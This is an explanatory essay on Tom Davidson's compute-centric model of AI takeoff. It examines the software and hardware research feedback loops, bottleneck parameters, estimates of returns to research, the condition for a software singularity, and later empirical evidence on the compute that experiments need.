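# Hardware and software research feedback loops in the compute-centric model of AI takeoff

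## What the takeoff model measures

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being useful in parts of the economy to being able to do virtually all the thinking work that people do. Researchers disagree about whether it would last months or decades. The Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation of that period. Tom Davidson built it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The model treats computing power, or compute, as the main driver of AI progress. In the simulation, AI gradually takes over research on algorithms and computer chips. This makes more compute available for AI, which then takes over more of the research.

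Davidson had practical reasons for estimating how long takeoff would last. A short takeoff leaves little time to act between the first clear evidence of danger and the point where it is too late, and little time for safety work on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. It also makes it more likely that one company or country ends up far ahead, because rivals have less time to catch up.

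Davidson was presenting a draft to other researchers by March 2023 (GovAI, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*). The report followed in June. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) summarised the argument and linked to three long parts with the detail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, wrote the code and ran the simulations. It also built a public website where anyone can change the parameters and rerun the model, introduced in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* (Epoch AI).

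### The debt to Bio Anchors

The takeoff model builds on a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system if algorithms stayed at their 2020 level. She measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Since nobody knew the answer, she based her estimates on biology. One anchor was the computation that a human brain performs, and another was the computation that all animal brains performed over the whole of evolution. According to Epoch AI's outline of her method, she spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the chance that all of them are far too low. On this approach, transformative AI becomes possible once larger training runs and better algorithms together meet the requirement.

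Davidson kept the premise that AGI could have been trained with 2020 algorithms given enough compute, and that better algorithms reduce the amount needed. AGI here means one or more AI systems that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His median estimate of the compute needed with 2020 algorithms is 1e36 FLOP (a 1 followed by 36 zeros). That is ten times Cotra's median, because he thought AGI would be harder to achieve than the transformative AI she was forecasting. The largest publicly known training run in mid-2022 used about 3e24 FLOP.

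Davidson singled out two major changes to Cotra's Bio Anchors model when he announced the draft in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In Bio Anchors, algorithms and chips improve along steady exponential curves, but Davidson made their progress depend on how much research people do. He also let AI do some of that research before AGI exists, which creates the feedback. An AI system that could do half of all office work would therefore bring AGI closer in Davidson's model, but wouldn't change Cotra's forecast.

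The takeoff model inherits two limitations. It assumes that AGI will come from improving and scaling up the existing kind of machine learning rather than from a wholly new approach, and it doesn't treat training data as a separate input.

### Effective compute

The central quantity is the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

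"Software" means the quality of AI algorithms, measured by how much they achieve per physical operation compared with 2020 algorithms. If later algorithms achieve with one operation what 2020 algorithms achieved with ten, software stands at 10. FLOP per dollar measures hardware quality, and the last term is the developer's spending on computation for that one run.

Suppose software becomes twice as efficient, FLOP per dollar triples and spending doubles. The developer can then buy six times as many operations, each twice as effective, so effective compute rises twelvefold, slightly more than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten). In the model, a twelvefold rise that came entirely from a bigger budget would produce an equally capable AI.

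In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft questioned whether software and hardware should be multiplied like this, because better algorithms may be worth more when there is more compute to run them on. The reviewer's main evidence was a 2021 comparison by Droppo and Elibol of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with an older type called LSTMs. The transformers' advantage grew with scale. If that pattern held from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP, a fixed multiplier would understate the benefit of transformers by a factor of about 150. That figure deserves little trust because it stretches one comparison across twelve orders of magnitude, but an error in this direction would mean that software counts for more than Davidson's formula allows.

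Later evidence fits the reviewer's worry, though it doesn't prove the alternative formula. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts had been close on spending and hardware prices. Their main error was in how fast algorithms would improve. Both assumed about 30% a year, while a later estimate put it at about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of an image-recognition benchmark, and algorithms improve faster on hard frontier tasks than on easy ones like that.

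### Takeoff time

Davidson measures takeoff as the number of calendar years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses a later period, from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thought there was more disagreement about it.

A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that goes on in the brain. For example, a plumber is doing a cognitive task when working out why a boiler has failed, but not when turning a wrench. The model weights each task by its share of what people earned in 2020. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so AI that could automate 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year. The choice of 20% as the starting point is arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% was too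 low, since one success such as self-driving vehicles might reach it, and 50% too high, since AI might already be transforming the world by then.

An AI system can "readily" do a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows around it, and could finish this work within a year if they made it a priority.

The definition of AGI depends on whether AI can perform tasks, while takeoff time depends on whether it could automate them. AI can perform a task once it is capable enough, but it could automate the task only when there is also enough compute to run copies in place of everyone who does it now. The *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text behind Davidson's summary, gives the example of email. If people write a billion emails a day, AI could automate email only when the world's chips can run enough copies to write more than a billion equally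 good ones a day.

With Davidson's central numbers, hardware that can train an AGI could also run enough copies to replace the world's workers. Hardware that gets through 1e36 operations in four months, or about 10 million seconds, performs 1e29 operations a second. He estimates that one AGI needs 1e16 operations a second, so the same hardware could run about ten trillion of them. If AGI took far less compute to train, though, the first one might appear before there were enough chips to run that workforce, and the shortage of copies would hold automation back.

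Both ideas concern what AI *could* do, so time counts toward takeoff even if regulators forbid its use or customers don't trust it. Davidson expected shorter delays in adopting AI for AI research and chip production than elsewhere, because neither deals directly with the public. Those are the two areas where a delay would slow the feedback.

### The effective FLOP gap

The length of takeoff depends partly on the effective FLOP gap, Davidson's term for how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess is that the 20% level takes a training run of 1e32 effective FLOP and that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks takes 1e36, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. The twelvefold rise in the earlier example would cover a little over a quarter of those orders of magnitude. The model interpolates between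 the two points, so each increase in the largest training run lets AI perform more tasks. Davidson considered gaps from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible.

Evidence on the size of the gap is thin and conflicting. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used around 300 times as much effective compute as its predecessor GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about 5 orders of magnitude. Brain size suggests a smaller gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolated "heroically", as he put it, to a gain of 120 points for a brain ten times larger, which would correspond to perhaps 100 times the training compute. The difficulty of partly automating a job also narrows the gap. The tasks in most jobs are interconnected, so AI that can usefully do some of them may arrive only shortly before AI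 that can do them all.

The reviewer rated the handling of this evidence a serious problem. People who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, whereas AI can far exceed us at arithmetic and fail at something a child can do. The gap has to cover the range from AI's easiest task to its hardest, and comparisons between larger and smaller brains miss most of that range. At best they give a minimum size for the gap. Davidson had blended such minimums with his direct estimates, but it is more sensible to take the largest of several minimums. The objection seems right, and Davidson himself wrote that the brain comparisons ignore AI's uneven strengths. It implies that 4 may be too low.

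The gap between the compute needed for AI that can do a fifth of the work and the compute needed for AGI is an input to the simulation, not a result. The simulation then models how the feedback loops drive progress across that gap. If the requirement for AGI stays at 1e36 FLOP, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings AGI sooner, because AI that can do a fifth of the work then needs less compute, so it arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research.

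### Wake-up

AI investment was tens of billions of dollars a year when Davidson was writing. He believed that AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions to the world economy, and concluded that investors and governments had not yet recognized this potential. In the model, they recognize it all at once, at a moment Davidson calls wake-up. He sets wake-up at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year by the same arithmetic as before. Takeoff begins at 20%, so investment is normally already rising rapidly by then.

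After wake-up, the labour and equipment that people devote to hardware research grow by about 17% a year, up from 4%. Growth in human effort on software research rises less, from about 20% to 25%. Developers also rapidly increase the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run, until it reaches a cap of around 10%. This gives effective compute a quick, one-time boost. A growing share of compute also goes to running AI systems that do research.

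Davidson chose these rates by looking at how fast countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War, how long a chip factory takes to build and how quickly American research budgets grew after the war. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls the results "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The switch between rates is also crude, because it happens all at once at 6%. Real investors respond to revenue and impressive demonstrations, but Davidson did not try to model either in detail.

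### The two loops

The simulation moves forward in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, determines which tasks AI can perform and whether there is enough compute to run the necessary copies of the AI, and assigns those tasks to AI. Some of them are hardware and software research tasks, so automating them makes effective compute grow faster in later steps.

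The software loop works by improving algorithms, so it doesn't require new factories. AI does part of the work of AI researchers, so better algorithms arrive sooner and the same chips yield more effective compute. Developers use that compute to train more capable AI and to run more copies of it, and these systems take over more of the research.

In the hardware loop, AI does part of the work of improving chips. Each dollar then buys more computation, which allows larger training runs that produce AI able to do more of the chip research. This loop is slower than the software loop because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build factories before they can make a better chip. The model includes a delay for this.

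The two loops also reinforce each other, since better algorithms make each new chip more valuable and cheaper computation leaves more of it for research on algorithms. AI also raises the world's output, and part of the extra income pays for more chips. Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the economy at large. The model measures takeoff from the point when AI could take over 20% of all cognitive tasks. By then, AI may already be doing 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, so both loops are running before takeoff starts.

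## How automated research speeds up algorithms and chips

At each time step, the simulation first determines which tasks AI can perform and whether there is enough compute to run AI in place of the people who do them now. There is usually enough for research tasks. The *Takeoff speeds report* counts 1.6 million people in AI software research in 2022, and acknowledges that this is ten to a hundred times too many. The error matters little because automation is nearly always limited by the size of the training run, not the number of people to replace.

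Next, the simulation divides the world's workers, equipment and effective compute among three activities: producing ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives equations of the same form for calculating each activity's output from these inputs. Ordinary production pays for the next step's equipment and chips, hardware research raises FLOP per dollar, and software research improves algorithms. The number of human workers follows a path fixed in advance, so AI is the only kind of labour that grows in response to progress.

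Better algorithms and chips speed up further research by making AI capable of new tasks and by letting more copies work on each task that AI already does. An advance can have one effect without the other. For example, a new algorithm might reduce the compute needed to train AI but not the compute needed to run it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore gives each effect its own parameter in a model of AI research. The first is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and the second is the percentage by which it raises the research that AI does per unit of compute.

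### The simple equations

Davidson explained the mechanism with a simplified version of his model. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. For software, it is:

software research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the automated fraction, the share of tasks that AI performs. Research input depends only on people when f is 0 and only on compute when f is 1. In between, f sets the weight of each. If AI does a quarter of the tasks, doubling the compute raises research input by about 19%, and doubling the number of people raises it by about 68%.

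The equation also shows when AI starts to matter more than hiring. The growth rate of research input is (1−f) times the growth rate of L plus f times the growth rate of C. Davidson used a rough figure of 100% a year for the growth of effective compute, so AI adds f × 100% to the growth of research input. (His rates are continuously compounded, so 100% means multiplying by about 2.7 each year.) After wake-up, the point where investment takes off, human effort in software grows by 25% a year. AI's contribution reaches that level when f is 0.25.

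This comparison is rough. People contribute only through the tasks they still do, so under a strict reading of the equation the crossover is at 0.2, where AI and people each add 20%. But the equation leaves out bottlenecks, which weaken AI's contribution, and the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests in a footnote that about 0.35 is more realistic.

Hardware research also needs physical equipment, for example to test materials and new chip designs:

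hardware research input = K^a × L^((1−a)(1−f)) × C^((1−a)f)

K is the equipment and a is its weight, which Davidson set at 0.3. He based this on how research budgets in general divide between equipment and labour, not on figures for the chip industry. Since AI can take over only the cognitive 70%, it adds 0.7 × f × 100% to growth. At f = 0.25 that is 17.5%, close to the 17% a year at which human investment in hardware research grows after wake-up. Software and hardware share the same threshold by coincidence. Equipment reduces AI's effect on hardware research, but human investment there also grows more slowly, so AI needs to add less growth to exceed it.

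The third component of effective compute, spending on chips, responds later. Davidson assumed that it rises with world output and that equipment accounts for half of that output. On those assumptions, AI outweighs rising human investment only once it does about 45% of cognitive tasks.

If AI is already doing 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research when takeoff begins, it is adding more to the growth of software research than new researchers are, even on the more cautious figure of 0.35.

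### Bottlenecks

The Cobb-Douglas version implausibly implies that if AI can do just 1% of research tasks, enough copies of it can raise research input without limit, even though people still do the other 99%. The full simulation therefore uses a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) function, in which plentiful work on some tasks only partly makes up for scarce work on others. As AI does more work on a task, extra work on it becomes less valuable and the tasks left to people become more important. Similarly, farming's share of economic output has shrunk, while the shares of education and healthcare, which are harder to automate, have grown.

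The parameter rho sets how much scarce tasks limit total output. When rho is zero, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas, and more negative values make the limit stricter. Davidson's best guess is −0.5.

Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks. The people who did them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets 1/(1−x) times as much human work. AI has to at least match that level on its own tasks, so total output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−x). Running more copies raises it further, up to a maximum of

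1/(1−x)^(1 − 1/rho)

With rho at −0.5, the exponent is 3, so if AI does half of the tasks, research goes 2 to 8 times as fast, depending on how many copies are running. Research goes about 1.25 to 2 times as fast if AI does 20% of the tasks, and 4 to 64 times as fast if it does 75%. This gain multiplies the gain from hiring, so if automation and new staff each double research input, the total quadruples. These figures describe the immediate effect, before faster research uses up the easier discoveries.

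The formula also implies that, with a fixed set of automated tasks, extra copies bring research closer to the maximum but never past it. To keep speeding up research, AI has to keep taking over new tasks, which requires larger training runs or better algorithms.

Davidson admitted that the evidence for rho is only weakly relevant, and the value chosen makes a large difference. If rho were −1, the exponent would be 2, and automating half the tasks could speed up research by at most 4 times instead of 8. The lower end of the range also depends on people switching to the remaining tasks immediately. This assumption is reasonable when AI takes over part of a researcher's job, such as writing code, but less so when AI replaces an entire occupation and the people in it can't do the remaining work.

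The simulation also limits the speed-up by including some tasks that only equipment can do, not people or AI. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment could speed up hardware research by about 100 times. They could raise world output only about sixfold. Within the model, this limit matters mainly near full automation, because a cap of 100 times hardly restricts research early in takeoff.

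In software research, the computers that run experiments take the place of equipment. The simulation measures this input in physical operations, not effective compute, so a better algorithm doesn't add to it. The software loop can run for a while on existing chips, but it still depends partly on hardware.

### Delays in chip production

Developers can use a better algorithm on every chip they already own, but a better chip design helps only after manufacturers have made the chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and adds 30 a year. An algorithm that is twice as efficient immediately raises effective compute from 100 to 200. A design that doubles the computation each dollar buys raises the next year's production from 30 to 60, so at the end of that year the world has 160 units instead of 130. The simulation tracks both the stock of chips and each year's production, and can also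 add a delay for upgrading or building factories.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI and the economy, treats this side in more detail. Software gains in GATE likewise apply to the whole stock of compute, and hardware gains only to new purchases. The stock loses about 30% of its capacity each year as chips fail or become obsolete. The cost of adding compute rises more than quadratically with the pace of investment. A new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. GATE also has physical ceilings on efficiency. When software is halfway to its ceiling on a logarithmic scale, a given research effort produces half the growth it would without the ceiling.

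GATE models research itself more crudely. Software and hardware efficiency grow with research spending, and the model doesn't track human and AI labour separately. Automation makes the economy richer, which can pay for more research, but a dollar of research produces the same progress whether AI can do 5% of the work or 95%. Epoch suggests lowering an exponent to represent human bottlenecks, but the user then has to decide in advance how serious those bottlenecks are. GATE is useful for checking how fast the world could build up its stock of chips, but not for determining how much AI researchers would speed up progress, because it leaves out the direct effect of AI labour on research.

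### The shortage of compute for experiments

The main objection to the software loop is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Researchers have to train models to find out whether a new method works, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips can't run more experiments than a thousand people could. Davidson returned to the problem in 2025 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. It sets out the sceptic's argument that researchers could make better use of their experiments for a while, but once they had made those improvements, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down because new ideas get harder to find and take more experiments to discover.

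In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and compute in AI research, which measures how readily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is below 1, even unlimited AI labour with a fixed amount of compute can raise research input only up to a ceiling, while above 1 there is no ceiling. Davidson's rho of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.67, so his model already has such a ceiling.

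Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest they can easily substitute one for the other. In the first version of the analysis, the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which means that compute per employee rises by about 2.6% when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute.

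The second version assumes that useful experiments must be near the scale of a company's largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so cheaper chips don't necessarily allow more experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced the amount of research compute with the number of such experiments it could run. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

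| Data used by Whitfill and Wu | Elasticity, research compute | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. This understates the difference in the first check, which calculates compute prices differently and gives an estimate below 1, the threshold that matters for the argument.

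The second version has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to all four companies in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by construction. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the fit looks so good. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong". In the first version, which uses the same assumption, the apparent response to cheaper chips may partly reflect companies' decisions to train larger models for other reasons. The study is useful for showing what the dispute depends on, but its numbers give little reason to prefer either side.

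### Choosing better experiments

One reply to the objection is that good researchers need fewer experiments. They can drop a bad idea sooner, learn more from each result, and test on a small model what others would test on a large one. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company that can draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed, but if AI becomes better at it than people, the same chips will support more research.

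Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built *TasteVal*, a direct test of part of this skill. It consists of eight open-ended AI research problems, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no code. A separate AI, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments, so a model couldn't score higher just by being a better programmer. Each attempt used a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, and ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

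Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Nvidia. They paid the experts to read up on the relevant field first, and gave them the same AI assistant for coding and the same limits on compute. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for the models. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much chip time each side needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 hours and the model used 20, the model was twice as efficient.

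The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

This is good evidence that better judgement can replace some computation. Davidson's simulation leaves out this effect. In it, the compute available for experiments depends only on the chips, however well researchers choose what to run, so it may understate the software loop in this respect.

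A single gain of 2.3 times wouldn't defeat the objection, though, because the sceptic already accepts that researchers can make better use of their experiments up to a point. The question is whether AI keeps improving, which the three-month doubling suggests, but that trend covers less than a year. The models' final scores relative to the experts', ignoring the compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the problems to leave plenty of room above the expert level, so a ceiling on scores is unlikely to explain this. The models are reaching the experts' results much sooner, but they aren't going beyond them at the same accelerating pace. That is roughly what one would expect if each further improvement takes more experiments to find.

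The saving is also in time rather than in the number of chips. Each run used one chip and did one experiment after another, so a model could learn from every result before choosing the next test. A company with thousands of chips runs many experiments at once and can't use the results of one to design another that is already running. The problems were also all small, with quick feedback and clear scores. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on whether lessons from small experiments hold for the largest models, and TasteVal doesn't test this.

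Uses of compute other than experiments could also hold research back. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that trains new models as separate possible bottlenecks. A company that halves the compute it needs for experiments still needs compute to train the model that uses what it learned.

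## When the loops accelerate and when they fade

Every advance in algorithms or chips speeds the loops up by making more computing power available for research, but it also slows them down by using up some of the easier discoveries. Davidson measured the balance between these effects with the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

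If r is 2, doubling the total research makes algorithms four times as efficient. The lower r is, the faster ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it, which is twice as much when r is 1 and about 15% more when r is 5. Economists have estimated that r is about a third for the economy as a whole, so each doubling there takes eight times as much research as the last.

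Davidson estimated r by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research. For hardware, he compared FLOP per dollar with inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research.

| Period | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

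He used 5.2, the figure for GPUs, which run most AI. That figure is GPU progress divided by the whole industry's research spending. Research spending on AI chips alone probably grew faster, which would make r lower.

With r at 5.2, research growing by 17% a year would eventually double FLOP per dollar about every nine months. But r applies to cumulative research, so if annual spending starts growing by 17% a year, the total built up over decades keeps growing at close to its old rate for years. Davidson put the lag at more than ten years.

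### The thin evidence on software

Much less evidence supports the software estimate. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* found that the compute needed to match a well-known image-recognition system from 2012 halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by 52% a year. For research input, Davidson used a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted the researchers who published papers on computer vision and weighted them by salaries in their countries. That measure grew by about 20% a year. Dividing 52% by 20% gives an r of about 2.5.

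Davidson then halved this to 1.25, following Cotra's Bio Anchors report. Researchers working on image recognition get quick, clear feedback, which they may not get when working towards AGI. People also tend to measure progress in the fields where it is fastest. But algorithms that help most at large scale, like the transformer, could make progress towards AGI faster than these measurements suggest. Halving is a reasonable guess, but no data supports an adjustment of that particular size.

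The input figure is just as uncertain. Besiroglu's numbers imply growth of 36% a year in language research and 42% in research on graphs. Dividing the same 52% by 42% would give an r of 1.24 without any halving. On the other hand, the 20% is the growth of annual research, and cumulative research probably grew more slowly, which would raise r. Davidson's range for r in software was 0.8 to 5.

### The condition for a software singularity

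Suppose AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips, and 1,000 AIs take a year to double cumulative research. The next doubling requires twice as much work. By then, however, software is 2^r times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2^r times as many AIs. The second doubling therefore takes

2 / 2^r = 2^(1−r)

times as long as the first. With r at 1.25, there are about 2,380 AIs, and the second doubling takes 0.84 years, or ten months. With r at 0.8, there are only about 1,740, and it takes 1.15 years, or nearly fourteen months. The dividing line is r = 1. Above it, progress gets faster and faster, which Davidson called a software singularity. Below it, progress fades unless the supply of chips grows.

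The name comes from the equation, which gives infinitely good software after about 6.3 years if r stays at 1.25, because the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. The simulation prevents this by lowering r as software approaches a physical limit. If the limit is six orders of magnitude away and r starts at 2, r falls to 1 after software improves by three orders of magnitude, and the acceleration stops.

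A singularity in this sense needn't be abrupt. If returns diminish at all, each doubling of software takes more than half as long as the one before. Davidson therefore thought that a sudden takeoff was more likely to come from a quick transition to AGI than from the loop afterwards.

He put the chance of a software singularity at about 65%. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he started from an r of 2.9, based on how fast image-recognition systems became cheaper to run. He lowered it to 2.2 because research on that problem probably grew faster than the field as a whole, to 1.7 because some gains may have been one-off, and to 1.1 because r should fall before AGI arrives. That final value is so close to 1 that a slightly larger correction at any step would put it below 1. It left him about 50% confident that making AI cheaper to run would be enough on its own to cause a singularity. Allowing for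 more capable AI raised that to 85%, and allowing for possible bottlenecks lowered it to 65%. These odds are mostly judgement. He expected the acceleration to last for two or three orders of magnitude.

### Equipment, crowding and experiments

In hardware research, better chips add AI labour but no laboratory equipment. Equipment has a weight of a = 0.3, so doubling the AI labour multiplies research input by only 2^0.7. The condition for acceleration becomes (1−a) × r > 1, and with r at 5.2, the left side is about 3.6. Davidson considered this condition less important than the software one because delays in chip production would slow the hardware loop anyway. The two loops can also accelerate together when neither would alone.

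The parallelisation penalty, lambda, accounts for the duplicated work and poor coordination that come with more researchers. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of research by 2^lambda, which is about 1.6 if lambda is two-thirds, Davidson's rough guess. With this penalty, the 2^r times as many AIs in the derivation above do only 2^(r × lambda) times as much useful research, so the condition for a software singularity becomes r × lambda > 1.

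The penalty for researchers getting in each other's way doesn't make a singularity less likely, because the historical evidence determines the product of lambda and r. The researchers behind the historical data faced the same penalty. If their useful output grew more slowly than their numbers, each unit of it must have achieved more. An observed ratio of 2.5 implies an r of 2.5 if there is no penalty and 3.75 if lambda is two-thirds, and multiplying by lambda gives 2.5 either way.

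The condition also leaves out software research's need for physical compute, which the full simulation includes. With a fixed stock of chips, that need limits how fast research can go. Near the limit, cumulative research grows by about the same amount each year, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the last. An r above 1 can produce acceleration for a while, but it must end without more chips.

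### The first doubling after AGI

The threshold shows whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it is when AI takes over the research. In Davidson's worked example, 20,000 good researchers initially double software efficiency in two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumed that by the time AGI arrived, a doubling would take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years.

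He also assumed that AGI takes 1e32 effective FLOP to train, far below his median of 1e36, and that the training run lasts four months. A tenth of the same hardware could then run 100 million AGIs. Dividing 4 million researcher-years among them gives 0.04 years, or about two weeks. The *Takeoff speeds report* rounds this to about a month.

The example ignores the parallelisation penalty, which matters when the workforce grows suddenly. On the same assumptions, the human workforce would have reached 2 million and would still be doubling software every two years. A hundred million AGIs are 50 times as many, but with lambda at two-thirds they would make progress only about 14 times as fast, so the doubling would take nearly eight weeks. Davidson also expected each AGI to be about 60 times as productive as a human researcher, because it would think faster, never sleep and be better motivated.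 That would shorten the doubling time further, but he noted that experiments could become a bottleneck once software was doubling every couple of weeks.

### Estimates since 2023

Later work usually writes the model as

dA/dt = A^(1−beta) × E^lambda

A is the quality of software, E is the amount of research labour, and beta measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson's r is 1/beta. When AI does all the research with a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(lambda−beta). Growth speeds up if lambda is greater than beta, or equivalently if r × lambda > 1.

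*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses r for lambda/beta, so its figures correspond to Davidson's r × lambda. It reports estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. All three central values are above the threshold of 1, but the 90% intervals are wide. The widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7, and only one of the three excludes values below 1.

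Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume that the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The average lambda behind this result is 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of a parallelisation penalty. Halving both lambda and beta would keep their ratio the same, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17.

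The calculation is cautious in another respect, because it starts from today's pace of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's existing hardware could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, a range that includes Davidson's 100 million. A workforce that size should make even the first doubling take less than 4.5 months, unless experiments slow the research.

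A recent estimate is that better software now doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Davidson assumed a doubling time of about 2.5 years, nearly seven times as long. The faster doubling doesn't show that r is higher than he thought, because r also depends on how fast research grew. If efficiency and cumulative research both grow four times as fast as expected, r stays the same.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reaches a similar result. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, but staff at leading AI companies also grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold. Assuming research effort also tripled each year gives an r of about 1, slightly below Davidson's 1.25, even though algorithms improved about four times as fast as he assumed.

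However, estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The last column of this table shows each growth rate divided by the same tripling of research effort.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Doubling time | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 21 months | 0.4 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 9 months | 0.8 |
| Initial training, estimate used above | 3 times | 8 months | 1.0 |
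| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 7 months | 1.1 |
| Training efficiency, Chan and colleagues | 6.3 times | 4.5 months | 1.7 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 4 months | 2.1 |

The implied values of r are rough, since the estimates cover different years and research effort didn't always triple. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If recent progress came partly from that increase, dividing the progress by a tripling of effort makes r look too high. These figures also count experiment compute as research effort. With a fixed stock of chips, only the labour grows, so the r that matters for a software singularity is lower.

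The evidence is also limited because it all comes from years when developers were rapidly adding compute, which algorithms like the transformer need to show their full advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which better algorithms raise capability only until they match the available training compute. In that case, past progress would look impressive, but the software loop would stall soon after the supply of chips stopped growing. A more hopeful explanation is that researchers concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected more compute, and would have found different improvements without it. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because compute and algorithms improved together.

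### Cheaper AI and better AI

The derivation assumes that doubling software quality doubles the AI workforce, which is true if the improvement halves the compute needed to run each AI. But Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI research measure the compute needed for training. More efficient training allows a developer to build a more capable AI with the same chips, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. Many mediocre researchers might never make a discovery that one brilliant researcher would, so counting researchers could understate the benefit of capability.

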